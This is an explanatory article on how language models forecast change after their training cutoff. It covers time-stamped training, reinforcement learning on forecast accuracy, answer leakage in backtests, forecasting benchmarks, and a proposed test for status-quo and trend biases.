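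AI models themselves go out of date quickly. The Gemini 3 model that doubted GPT-5 was real while editing a newsletter would probably not have recommended it for a new product. This is only an anecdote, and a search could correct the error. But an up-to-date recommendation can still rest on level persistence. AWS may withdraw GPT-6 Astra at any time from September 8, 2027, so a company that builds a product on it in December 2026 and expects the product to run for two years should plan to replace the model.

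## Training models to expect change

A date or a search tool gives a model more information when it forecasts. Training can change how it forecasts without that information. Developers can attach dates to the pretraining text, reward accurate forecasts, or give more weight to training examples in which past trends broke.

### Dating the training text

Most pretraining text has no label showing when it was written. If a model is trained on some text in which LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and other text in which he plays for the Lakers, it may have low confidence in both answers. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this by putting the year at the start of every training example, as in "year: 2014".

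Researchers took T5, an early Google model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, each labeled with its year. Only about 4% of the sentences named a year in that range, so the label usually added information missing from the text. For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without labels, and nine models on one year each. The table shows F1 scores on fill-in-the-blank facts whose answers change, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", and perplexity on news text. The later period in the table was new to all the models.

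| Training text | Facts, 2010–2018 (higher is better) | Facts, 2019–2020 | Perplexity, 2010–2018 (lower is better) | Perplexity, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, no labels | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| All years, with labels | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

The labels helped in both periods, but no model predicted the new answer to a fact that changed after 2018. The labelled model did better on later years because it kept giving the 2018 answer where that answer was still right.

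Dhingra and colleagues also tested whether a model learns which facts will soon change. They took facts that each model had right for 2018, changed the year in the prompt to each year from 2019 to 2029, and measured the probability of the 2018 answer. That probability fell for every model, and in the labelled model it fell faster for facts that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020. A forecaster likewise needs to become less confident over time that the office-holder with a 3% monthly chance of leaving is still in office, but the test doesn't show whether the models' confidence fell at the right rate.

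A second test used 86 questions about future locations. Some answers change every year (the host city of a basketball all-star game), some change every few years (the city an athlete plays in), and some almost never change (the city where a landmark stands). The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

Entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible city or country. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads its probability over more places. A version of T5 without the extra news training had low entropy for every year, so it was as sure about the distant future as about the present. Both models trained on all the years of news were less certain about later years, especially about things that change most often. The labelled model's entropy on landmarks stayed nearly constant until 2022, then rose.

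Training on dated text also made the model easier to update. When half of the new examples came from 2019 and half from earlier years, 10,000 more training steps worked as well as 300,000 steps of retraining on all the years, with little loss on older facts.

### Models trained to successive cutoffs

Researchers can also use dates to choose the text a model is trained on. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained separate small models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For each question, their system switches off every model whose slice ends after the question's date and combines the rest. With this method, errors that relied on future knowledge fell by up to 15%.

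Both projects aim to stop leakage in backtests, but neither method gives a model direct practice at anticipating what comes after its cutoff. Strict dating also leaves less text to train on. He and colleagues trained their base models on 70 billion tokens, whereas a Qwen model of similar size had 2.2 trillion. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 version's answers to the Qwen model's 12.6% of the time, and the 2024 version's 16.8%.

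The researchers checked for leakage by having each version complete a list of American presidents and the years they took office. No version gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. But the 1999 version answered "Obama" for the president who took office in 2021, so its training data may have included some later text. The five versions from 2003 to 2007 all gave "George W." for the president who took office in 2009, although the constitution bars a third term. The prompt required a name, and the models could not have known the successor's, so this answer may not reflect level persistence. The models are also weak, and gave wrong answers for 16 of the 83 elections within their training data.

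The researchers filtered the chat training data separately, using GPT-4.1 to screen the example conversations and keeping only those that someone could have written before 2000. Fine-tuning on shifted years can change the year a model states, so this filter may also affect which year the later versions treat as the present.

### One update, from question to reward

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on the accuracy of its forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used events that had already happened to avoid waiting for results.

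An update begins with a collection of news that stops at a chosen date. An automated system uses this news to write a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled days or weeks later. Qwen3-32B reads the question and articles from before the date, reasons in writing, and gives a probability. It does this four times, and the forecasts differ because its output is partly random. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has access to later news, determines what happened without seeing the forecasts.

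Each forecast then receives a reward, the log score:

Reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p and y mean the same as in the Brier score. The reward is at most zero, and a confident mistake is very costly. The next step compares each forecast with the other three:

Advantage = reward − average reward of the four forecasts

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It applies to the whole response, so it can change how the model reasons as well as the number it gives. Turtel and colleagues used 32 questions per update and 5,120 in total.

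Suppose the question is whether a minister will leave office within the month, the true chance is 10%, and the four forecasts are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

| Forecast | Reward if the minister leaves | Advantage | Reward if the minister stays | Advantage | Average advantage at a true chance of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.00 | −1.04 | −0.05 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.35 | −0.11 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
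| 20% | −1.61 | +0.35 | −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| 40% | −0.92 | +1.04 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −0.16 |

If the minister has a 10% chance of leaving, a 10% forecast scores best on average, but no single update favors it. The minister stays nine times out of ten, and each of those updates favors the 5% forecast. When the minister leaves, a much larger update favors 40%. The model learns the right probability only if it is trained on enough cases of both outcomes.

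A small change to the method can ruin this balance. In its usual form, the algorithm (Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that is 0.78 if the minister leaves and 0.18 if the minister stays, so the division shrinks the rare, informative updates relative to the common ones. The 5% forecast then has the highest average advantage. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the probability that the altered updates aim at when the group is large:

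Altered target = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

Here q is the true probability, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the reward when the event does and does not happen. For the minister, the target falls from 10% to about 2.5%. A developer could therefore train a model to favor the status quo without intending to. Ye and colleagues compared training with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing made probabilities too extreme and worsened the scores, but barely changed the share of top answers that were correct. *Future-as-Label* omits the division.

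### What trained forecasters gain

On 293 Metaculus questions, the training in *Future-as-Label* improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size scored 0.211. Qwen3-32B's calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model improved its Brier score only to 0.239.

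The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, which Turtel and colleagues say is after the model's cutoff. But *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that Alibaba has not published a cutoff for the model, Qwen3. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, after these forecasts, so the model may have remembered some of the outcomes.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. Most of the questions ask for a name or a place instead of yes or no. The researchers argue that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards because bad reasoning still leads to the right answer about half the time. Before cleaning, more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, and training on the uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting.

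The reward affected whether the model would name unlikely outcomes. With a reward based only on the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated honestly, earns an average of only 0.0025, while "Unknown" at 0% earns zero. The researchers added one point for each correct answer, which raises the average for the same guess to 0.0525 and still rewards honest probabilities. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers. This may be the most useful detail in the study, because forecasting abrupt change requires naming outcomes that probably won't happen.

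OpenForecaster scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the study's version of the Brier score. Its probabilities on questions reaching as far as 2028 were also more consistent with one another, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and nobody yet knows the answers to the latest questions.

In these studies, other software chose the articles that the model read. Two papers from October 2026 also train the model to search. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a Qwen3.5 model run up to three searches per question, read pages and then forecast, with filters to remove anything published after the question's date. After training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, the model attempted fewer searches (2.25 per question instead of 3.8) and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

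Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the model finished ahead of four leading commercial ones, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than all five systems. The test used only questions on which traders were undecided, which are hard, but the traders scored about 0.19.

An outcome reward can miss outdated assumptions in a model's reasoning, as one of the trained model's forecasts shows. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The model noted that year in its reasoning, but then searched for "Trump 2024 campaign Iran policy" and listed as an uncertainty whether he would change his approach "if elected 2024". It answered 20%, and no meeting took place. During training, that forecast would have earned 0.96 out of 1, because the reward depends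 only on the final probability and not on the reasoning behind it.

*ALPHABET* trains a model to search and forecast at several dates before each event is settled, so each outcome provides several training examples. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 1,028 events. Its Brier score, which here sums the errors over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

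Ye and colleagues then separated the effect of better searching from that of better judgment by giving different models the same sets of articles. The articles found by the trained model improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. It also won by 0.035 with no articles, so training had improved its default forecasts as well as its use of news.

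### How few breaks a batch contains

These gains come from ordinary events over short periods. Suppose the same rewards were applied to rare changes, and each of the 32 questions in an update asked whether a different office-holder would leave within a month. If the chance were always 3%, an update would contain about one departure on average, and 38% of updates would contain none (0.97^32).

Over many questions, a model that forecasts 3%, the correct probability, earns an average of 0.013 more per question than one that forecasts 1%. In a single update, the standard deviation of that average difference is about 0.034, more than twice the advantage itself. In the 38% of updates without a departure, the 1% forecast scores better on every question. The correct forecast's advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 840 questions.

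A large dataset can overcome that much noise. A set of 5,120 such questions would include about 154 departures, enough to estimate the monthly rate to within about half a percentage point. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) shows that the approach can work for fairly rare events. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to predict sharp monthly rises in an index of supply disruptions. These rises occurred in 14.9% of training cases and 10.4% of test cases.

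| Forecaster | Brier score | Correct among the 10% of cases rated most likely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B after training | 0.079 | 35% |
| Always the past rate | 0.095 | — |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.143 | 13% |

Both untrained models did worse than simply predicting the past rate. After training, the share of responses that started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%. The 35% is 16 correct warnings out of 46, all within four months, so the result is promising but imprecise.

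Regime changes are harder to learn because each one affects many questions at once. Suppose an economy shifts to a new regime about once every ten years. A training set covering seven months, like the one in *Future-as-Label*, has about a 6% chance of including a shift. If it includes none, its thousands of economic questions all come from the same regime, and adding more questions from those months doesn't help. If it includes one, the model has only one example to learn from and may learn that shifts are common.

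Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a downturn. Developers prefer to train on events from after a model's cutoff, because the model may remember earlier ones, and this restricts training to a short recent period.

Some studies further narrow the range of experience their models learn from. The supply-chain study dropped all data from before 2022 to avoid the volatility of the COVID-19 period, so its model learned about shocks within a fairly stable regime but not about the pandemic, the largest recent break. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions that traders priced between 10% and 90%, which excludes events the crowd considered very unlikely. OpenForecaster's training data leaves out questions with numerical answers. None of these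 rewards would therefore directly correct the explosive numerical forecasts that grew worse with post-training in Llama 3.1.

For events with few precedents, Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding a model partly for agreeing with the market price. If the true chance is 3%, a price of 5% is a better guide than a single outcome, which can only be 0 or 1. But if the crowd underestimates the chance of a break, the model would learn the same mistake.

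### Borrowing from earlier breaks

Economists have faced the same problem with much simpler models. In 2021, American consumer prices rose at an average annualized rate of 6.9%, and almost every forecaster had predicted far less. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) blames these errors on the data that forecasters fitted their models to.

The basic model is close to the one with ρ described at the start. Next month's inflation equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of this month's inflation, plus a correction for the latest surprise. Suppose that the constant is α_N in normal times and α_C during a supply crisis. A model fitted to the whole history finds roughly a weighted average:

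Fitted constant ≈ (T_N/T) × α_N + (T_C/T) × α_C

T_N and T_C are the numbers of normal and crisis months, and T is their total. As the number of normal months grows, the result moves closer to α_N, and the forecast falls further below the truth once a crisis begins. The inflationary years 1973 to 1980 make up only 13% of Stevanović's data, which run from 1960 to 2020. The model forecasts that inflation will settle at about 3.5% when it is fitted to all the data, but at about 8.3% when it is fitted only to 1973–1980.

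Stevanović tried several ways of borrowing from the 1970s. One fits the model only to those years. Another keeps the full model but adds the errors that it would have made in 1978, when inflation was also beginning to climb. A third weights each past month by how closely its growth in oil prices, z, resembles that of December 2020:

Weight of month t ∝ exp(−(zₜ − z_now)² / 2b²)

The constant b sets how quickly the weight falls as conditions differ. All the forecasts in the table use data up to December 2020.

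| Method | Forecast of average inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Fitted to all years | 3.5% |
| Switches between regimes automatically | 3.3% |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.0% |
| Fitted to 1973–1980 only | 6.2% |
| Fitted to all years, plus the errors of 1978 | 6.8% |
| Weighted by similarity of oil prices | 7.8% |
| Actual outcome | 6.9% |

More complex models did not help. The model that switches regimes automatically cannot react until it has data from the new regime, and there were none in December 2020.

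The success depends on picking the right precedent. Stevanović points to warning signs visible at the time, such as record pressure on supply chains, and reports using the 1970s for a forecast in May 2021. But the model fitted to 1973–1980 would predict high inflation in any year. Starting from inflation of 2%, it predicts about 6.5% a year later, whatever else is happening. The automatic weighting is also unreliable, since it predicted 2.2% inflation for prices excluding food and energy when the actual figure was 5.3%.

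An unsure forecaster can combine the two models. Giving the 1970s model a 20% weight would have raised the central forecast only to about 4.1%, but would have given high inflation a substantial probability.

### Could the same be done for language models?

For language models, this is so far an analogy. A simple inflation model has one constant and must average over regimes, while a language model can store what happened in the 1970s and use it when it is relevant to the prompt. But Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned currency reform in its forecast for Brazil and still followed the trend, which suggests that stored knowledge is not enough.

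A developer could reweight the questions used in reinforcement learning, but would have to select them by period rather than by outcome. If breaks occur in 5% of cases and the developer adds examples of them until they make up half of the training set, the model would learn to predict a 50% chance of a break where it should predict 5%. To avoid selecting questions by their answers, the developer could add every question from a turbulent period, including the many on which nothing happened. The developer would still have to keep turbulent periods rare enough in the training set that the model doesn't predict a crisis every year.

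The other obstacle is that current models' training data already includes how the crises of the 1970s and 2008 ended, so the models can recall the answers instead of forecasting. Training models to successive cutoffs offers a way around this. A model whose data ends in 2006 could train on questions from 2007 to 2009 without having seen the answers, if it were capable enough to benefit from the training.

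Stevanović tried the idea on language models through prompts instead of training. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o each forecast 2021 inflation both as an economist who had worked through the 1970s and as one whose career began in the mid-2000s. With data available in January 2021, forecasts averaged 3.9% in the experienced role and 2.4% in the younger one. With data available in October, the gap had shrunk from 1.5 to 0.4 percentage points.

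Both models had learned the real outcome in training. Stevanović argues that this knowledge affects both roles equally and so cancels out of the difference between them. It might not cancel out, because a prompt about the oil shocks could also lead a model to draw on later articles that compare 2021 with the 1970s. Even the experienced role's January forecast was three points too low.

Simulated histories would give models training examples of breaks with the past whose outcomes they could not have memorized. Lee and colleagues propose taking a real event, such as the third test flight of SpaceX's Starship in March 2024, and choosing an earlier date when the result was still uncertain. A language model would then write fictional news in which the flight fails, and the model in training would forecast from those articles. To keep the base rates roughly right, the developer would choose real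 or invented outcomes according to how likely each had seemed at that date.

Their paper proposes this method but does not test it. The method is mainly meant to make models reason from evidence instead of memory, but a developer could also use it to simulate epidemics that change course or currencies that collapse. The model would then learn how often such breaks happen from the simulation's design. If the designer made them too rare or too predictable, the model would learn that error.

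## Testing whether a model anticipates change

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. For slow changes the wait can last years, so researchers often use backtests, which ask about events that have already happened. A backtest is fair only if the model has no information about how those events turned out.

### How answers leak into a backtest

Published training cutoffs can be wrong by months. In *FinCutBench*, Li and colleagues date the end of a model's financial knowledge to the first month in which its accuracy on that month's news falls to the low level seen in later months. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Claude Haiku models, that month matched the published cutoff. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was June 2026, four months after the published cutoff. A researcher who trusted the published cutoff might credit the model with predicting an April interest-rate rise that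 was covered in its training data.

A model's reliable knowledge can also end before its published cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues estimate that the reliable knowledge of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, ends in September 2023, although OpenAI gives a date in mid-2024. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because its answer, September 2021, matches neither date. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on events from at least a few months after the published cutoff, or from after the model's release.

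Search results are a second source of leaks. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The results included a missile database first published in 2017, but its editors had since added launches through 2023.

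On 93 questions for which a page gave away the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with the strongest leaks. Some leaks reveal that nothing changed. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, it gives away the answer to whether there would be a war by 2024.

Search rankings can reveal information about later events even when the pages themselves are old and unaltered. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model that read those results could seem unusually alert to the risk of an outbreak.

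The third way an answer can leak is through the question itself. One forecasting dataset contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A question like that can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose a researcher collects 100 such questions, each about an event with a 5% chance per year, and after one year keeps only those that have resolved. About five remain, all with the answer yes, so a model that always predicts upheaval gets a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, and that the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions in another dataset trivial to answer.

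Questions written from news articles have a related problem. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so a question's details can reveal its answer. Daily Oracle, the benchmark on which accuracy fell from 2020 to 2024, includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this before a body was found there. Simple classifiers got more than 80% of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such clues.

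### Why a leak looks like foresight

Leaks improve a score most on the outcomes that were hardest to predict. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a partly remembered outcome pulls the forecast part of the way toward the truth:

Leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (the answer is fully leaked). A leak lowers the Brier score by w(2 − w) times the score the model would get without it. At w = 0.5, this is a 75% reduction.

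Suppose a forecaster with no leaked knowledge of the outcome gives a currency collapse a 5% chance. If the collapse happens, the forecast's Brier score is 0.9025, where lower is better. A leak with w = 0.5, which moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, raises the forecast to 52.5% and cuts the score to 0.226. If no collapse happens, the same leak lowers the score by only 0.002. The leak therefore improves the score hundreds of times more on a break than on an uneventful question.

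To test whether a model anticipates change, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same documents, except that only one copy saw the outcomes of the forecasting questions. They varied how many documents gave each outcome. With 64 documents per question, seeing the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. When no documents gave the outcomes, the two copies' scores did not differ significantly.

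The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. But four of five leading models did better on older questions than on newer ones even when every question had resolved after their cutoffs, because training data is more informative about the period just after it ends. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since without leakage accuracy should decline gradually. They found such a drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, and no significant leakage in five other models that had seemed to show it.

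### Live questions and replayed ones

Live tournaments avoid these leaks, but nobody can rerun one with a different model or different news. Two benchmarks from late 2026 are designed to avoid leaks and still be repeatable.

For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected evidence while the forecasting questions were still open. Starting on September 14, 2026, they queried four commercial search services every two days about 150 prediction-market questions and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, they showed the stored results to models in chronological order.

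In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, after that date had passed, and reconstructed the evidence available then. Models could search the live web and an archive of 20 million news pages captured before that date. Another language model, which did not see the question or its answer, screened the web pages for later information and withheld 16% of them.

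The table compares the two. Wang and colleagues publish a rescaled Brier score, which the table converts back.

| | Tao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome | Up to 14 days | 2 to 184 days |
| Who chose the searches | A separate model, in advance | The forecasting model |
| Best Brier score without evidence | 0.258 | 0.202 |
| Best Brier score with evidence | 0.217 | 0.173 |
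| Comparison with market prices | Every model did worse (market: 0.176) | Leading models did about as well, on 54 questions |

Tao and colleagues also measured how much leakage they had prevented by saving the search results. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 questions, using the search services' date filters. One service returned results that practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.224 with results saved from another service at the time, so much of its apparent skill would have come from leakage.

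Leakage is a smaller worry in the reconstructed test than this suggests. The archive, which cannot contain later pages, provided about four fifths of the improvement that models got from searching both sources. But the test has other weaknesses. Language models that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions, and all the questions share one date. That date is also close to the limit for GPT-6 Astra. The model's published cutoff is April 30, but *FinCutBench* estimates that its financial knowledge reaches its low level only in June.

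Differences in how much the models could search may explain the different results against the market. Tao and colleagues examined the cases where models trailed the market most, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing information as to misreading. Wang and colleagues let models make up to 100 searches and page visits per question. But the questions also differed, and 54 is a small sample.

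In July 2026 the Bank of Korea raised its interest rate after a long series of meetings without a change. Without news, the models in the reconstructed test gave no change a 60% to 83% chance. After they found reports of a split vote and rising inflation, they gave it at most 30%. Norway's central bank raised its rate in September. As that meeting approached, all four models in the live test became less confident of a rise, because the notes they carried forward focused on softer inflation, while market traders became more confident.

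Neither benchmark is designed to measure how well models judge rare changes. Tao and colleagues excluded questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. Wang and colleagues included many questions about whether a figure would differ from its latest value, but reported results by subject, not by how likely a change had seemed.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on questions that ended in a change can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose 5% of questions end in a change. On those questions, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one who always gives the correct 5% gets 0.9025. Over all the questions, the first still scores 0.25, but the second scores 0.0475.

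*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. One of its simulations compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) of 0.46, and the extremist had 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against the ideal forecaster's 0.96.

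Sorting questions by what was known beforehand avoids this problem. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives questions a 5% chance of change, about 5% of them should end in a change, but this does not hold for questions selected because a change occurred.

For forecasts of quantities, threshold-weighted scoring puts the emphasis on extremes without discarding the ordinary cases:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − H(z))² dz

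This is the CRPS formula with a weight w(z), which the researcher chooses in advance. The weight depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome, so the score still penalizes false alarms.

Suppose a town has 100 cases of a disease in a normal season and 1,000 in an epidemic, which occurs in one season out of 20. The researcher cares about large outbreaks, so she gives thresholds above 500 a weight of 1 and those below 500 a weight of 0.

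| Forecast every season | Score in epidemic seasons only | Average over all seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 500 | 25 |
| 1,000 cases | 0 | 475 |
| 95% chance of 100 cases, 5% chance of 1,000 | 451 | 23.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best score across all seasons but would lose to the alarmist if only epidemics counted. The honest forecaster's lead over the one who ignores epidemics is small, however, and weighting doesn't necessarily make such differences easier to detect. In most of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests did no better with weighted scores than with ordinary ones. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes a case where weighting did help identify the forecaster who was better at the extremes, so it makes sense to report both kinds of score.

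### A test for the three errors

A fair test would start with unresolved questions about topics such as office-holders, interest rates, prices and disease counts. Before any outcome is known, the researcher would use historical records to estimate the chance that each answer will change, then group the questions by that chance, such as below 5%, 5% to 20%, and 20% to 50%.

Each group needs its own score because an average hides skill at rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the other questions scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions gets a better score, about 0.10. Half of the questions should also be worded so that "no" means a change, because otherwise a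 habit of answering "no" could be mistaken for level persistence.

The researcher would then ask the model each question several times, each time stating a different date after its cutoff. Earlier dates would not work, since models told to ignore what they know still use much of it. Before asking for any forecasts, the researcher would ask for the current state of affairs and mark each answer as current at the cutoff, out of date, invented or refused, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with recurring facts. This would help show whether a model has the wrong starting fact or ignores elapsed time.

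At each date that has arrived, the model would answer under three conditions: with no news, with one sentence describing the current state of affairs, and with a full set of saved search results. Every model should get the same search results, because the choice of search service can affect scores more than the choice of model. In the test by Tao and colleagues, changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by 0.027.

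For quantities, the model would give a full range of percentiles, including the 1st and 99th, where explosive forecasts are easiest to see. Two simple baselines would show what the model adds, if anything. One assumes no change from the latest value and the other extends the recent trend, each with a margin of error based on its past errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

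### What each error would look like

The example of an office-holder with a 3% chance of leaving each month shows how the stated dates distinguish two of the errors. The first three columns give the forecast chance that the person in office at the cutoff will no longer be in office six months after the stated date. The last column gives the chance that today's office-holder, named in the prompt, will leave within six months.

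| Forecaster | Stated date just after the cutoff | 6 months later | 18 months later | 18 months later, with today's office-holder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| Outdated present | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Complete level persistence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model assumes the present is still its training cutoff, its answers would stay flat across dates but become correct once the prompt names the office-holder. The rise across dates is better evidence than any single answer because the true cutoff is uncertain. If a model's data ended four months later than its developer says, the correct probability that the office had changed hands by the 18-month date would be 35% instead of 42%.

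A model with level persistence would give probabilities of change that are too low, even when it has the date and the current facts. Real models would seldom answer 0%, so detecting the bias requires comparing forecasts with outcomes within each group. Among 400 independent questions that each have a 5% chance of change, about 20 changes should occur. A model whose forecasts averaged 2% would predict eight, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If its forecasts averaged about 5%, and were as accurate in the other groups, its preference for the status quo would be justified.

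To detect trend persistence, the researcher would choose series for their past growth, regardless of what they do next. If the model shows trend persistence, its median would stay close to the trend baseline, and at long horizons far more than 10% of outcomes would fall below its 10th percentile. The model might beat the no-change baseline a few weeks ahead but do worse than it a year ahead. Level persistence would produce the opposite error on the same series, with too many outcomes above the 90th percentile. Yes-or-no versions of the questions could miss the worst cases of trend persistence, as they did for measles.

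The series and questions would have to start on many different dates. Otherwise, a model could score very well through one lucky guess about a recession or pandemic. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods for this reason.

The comparison across stated dates could begin the day a model is released, because answers to the prompts without news can be compared before any outcomes are known. The rest of the test can't finish until the forecasts resolve, and a model could be retired before its 18-month forecasts do.
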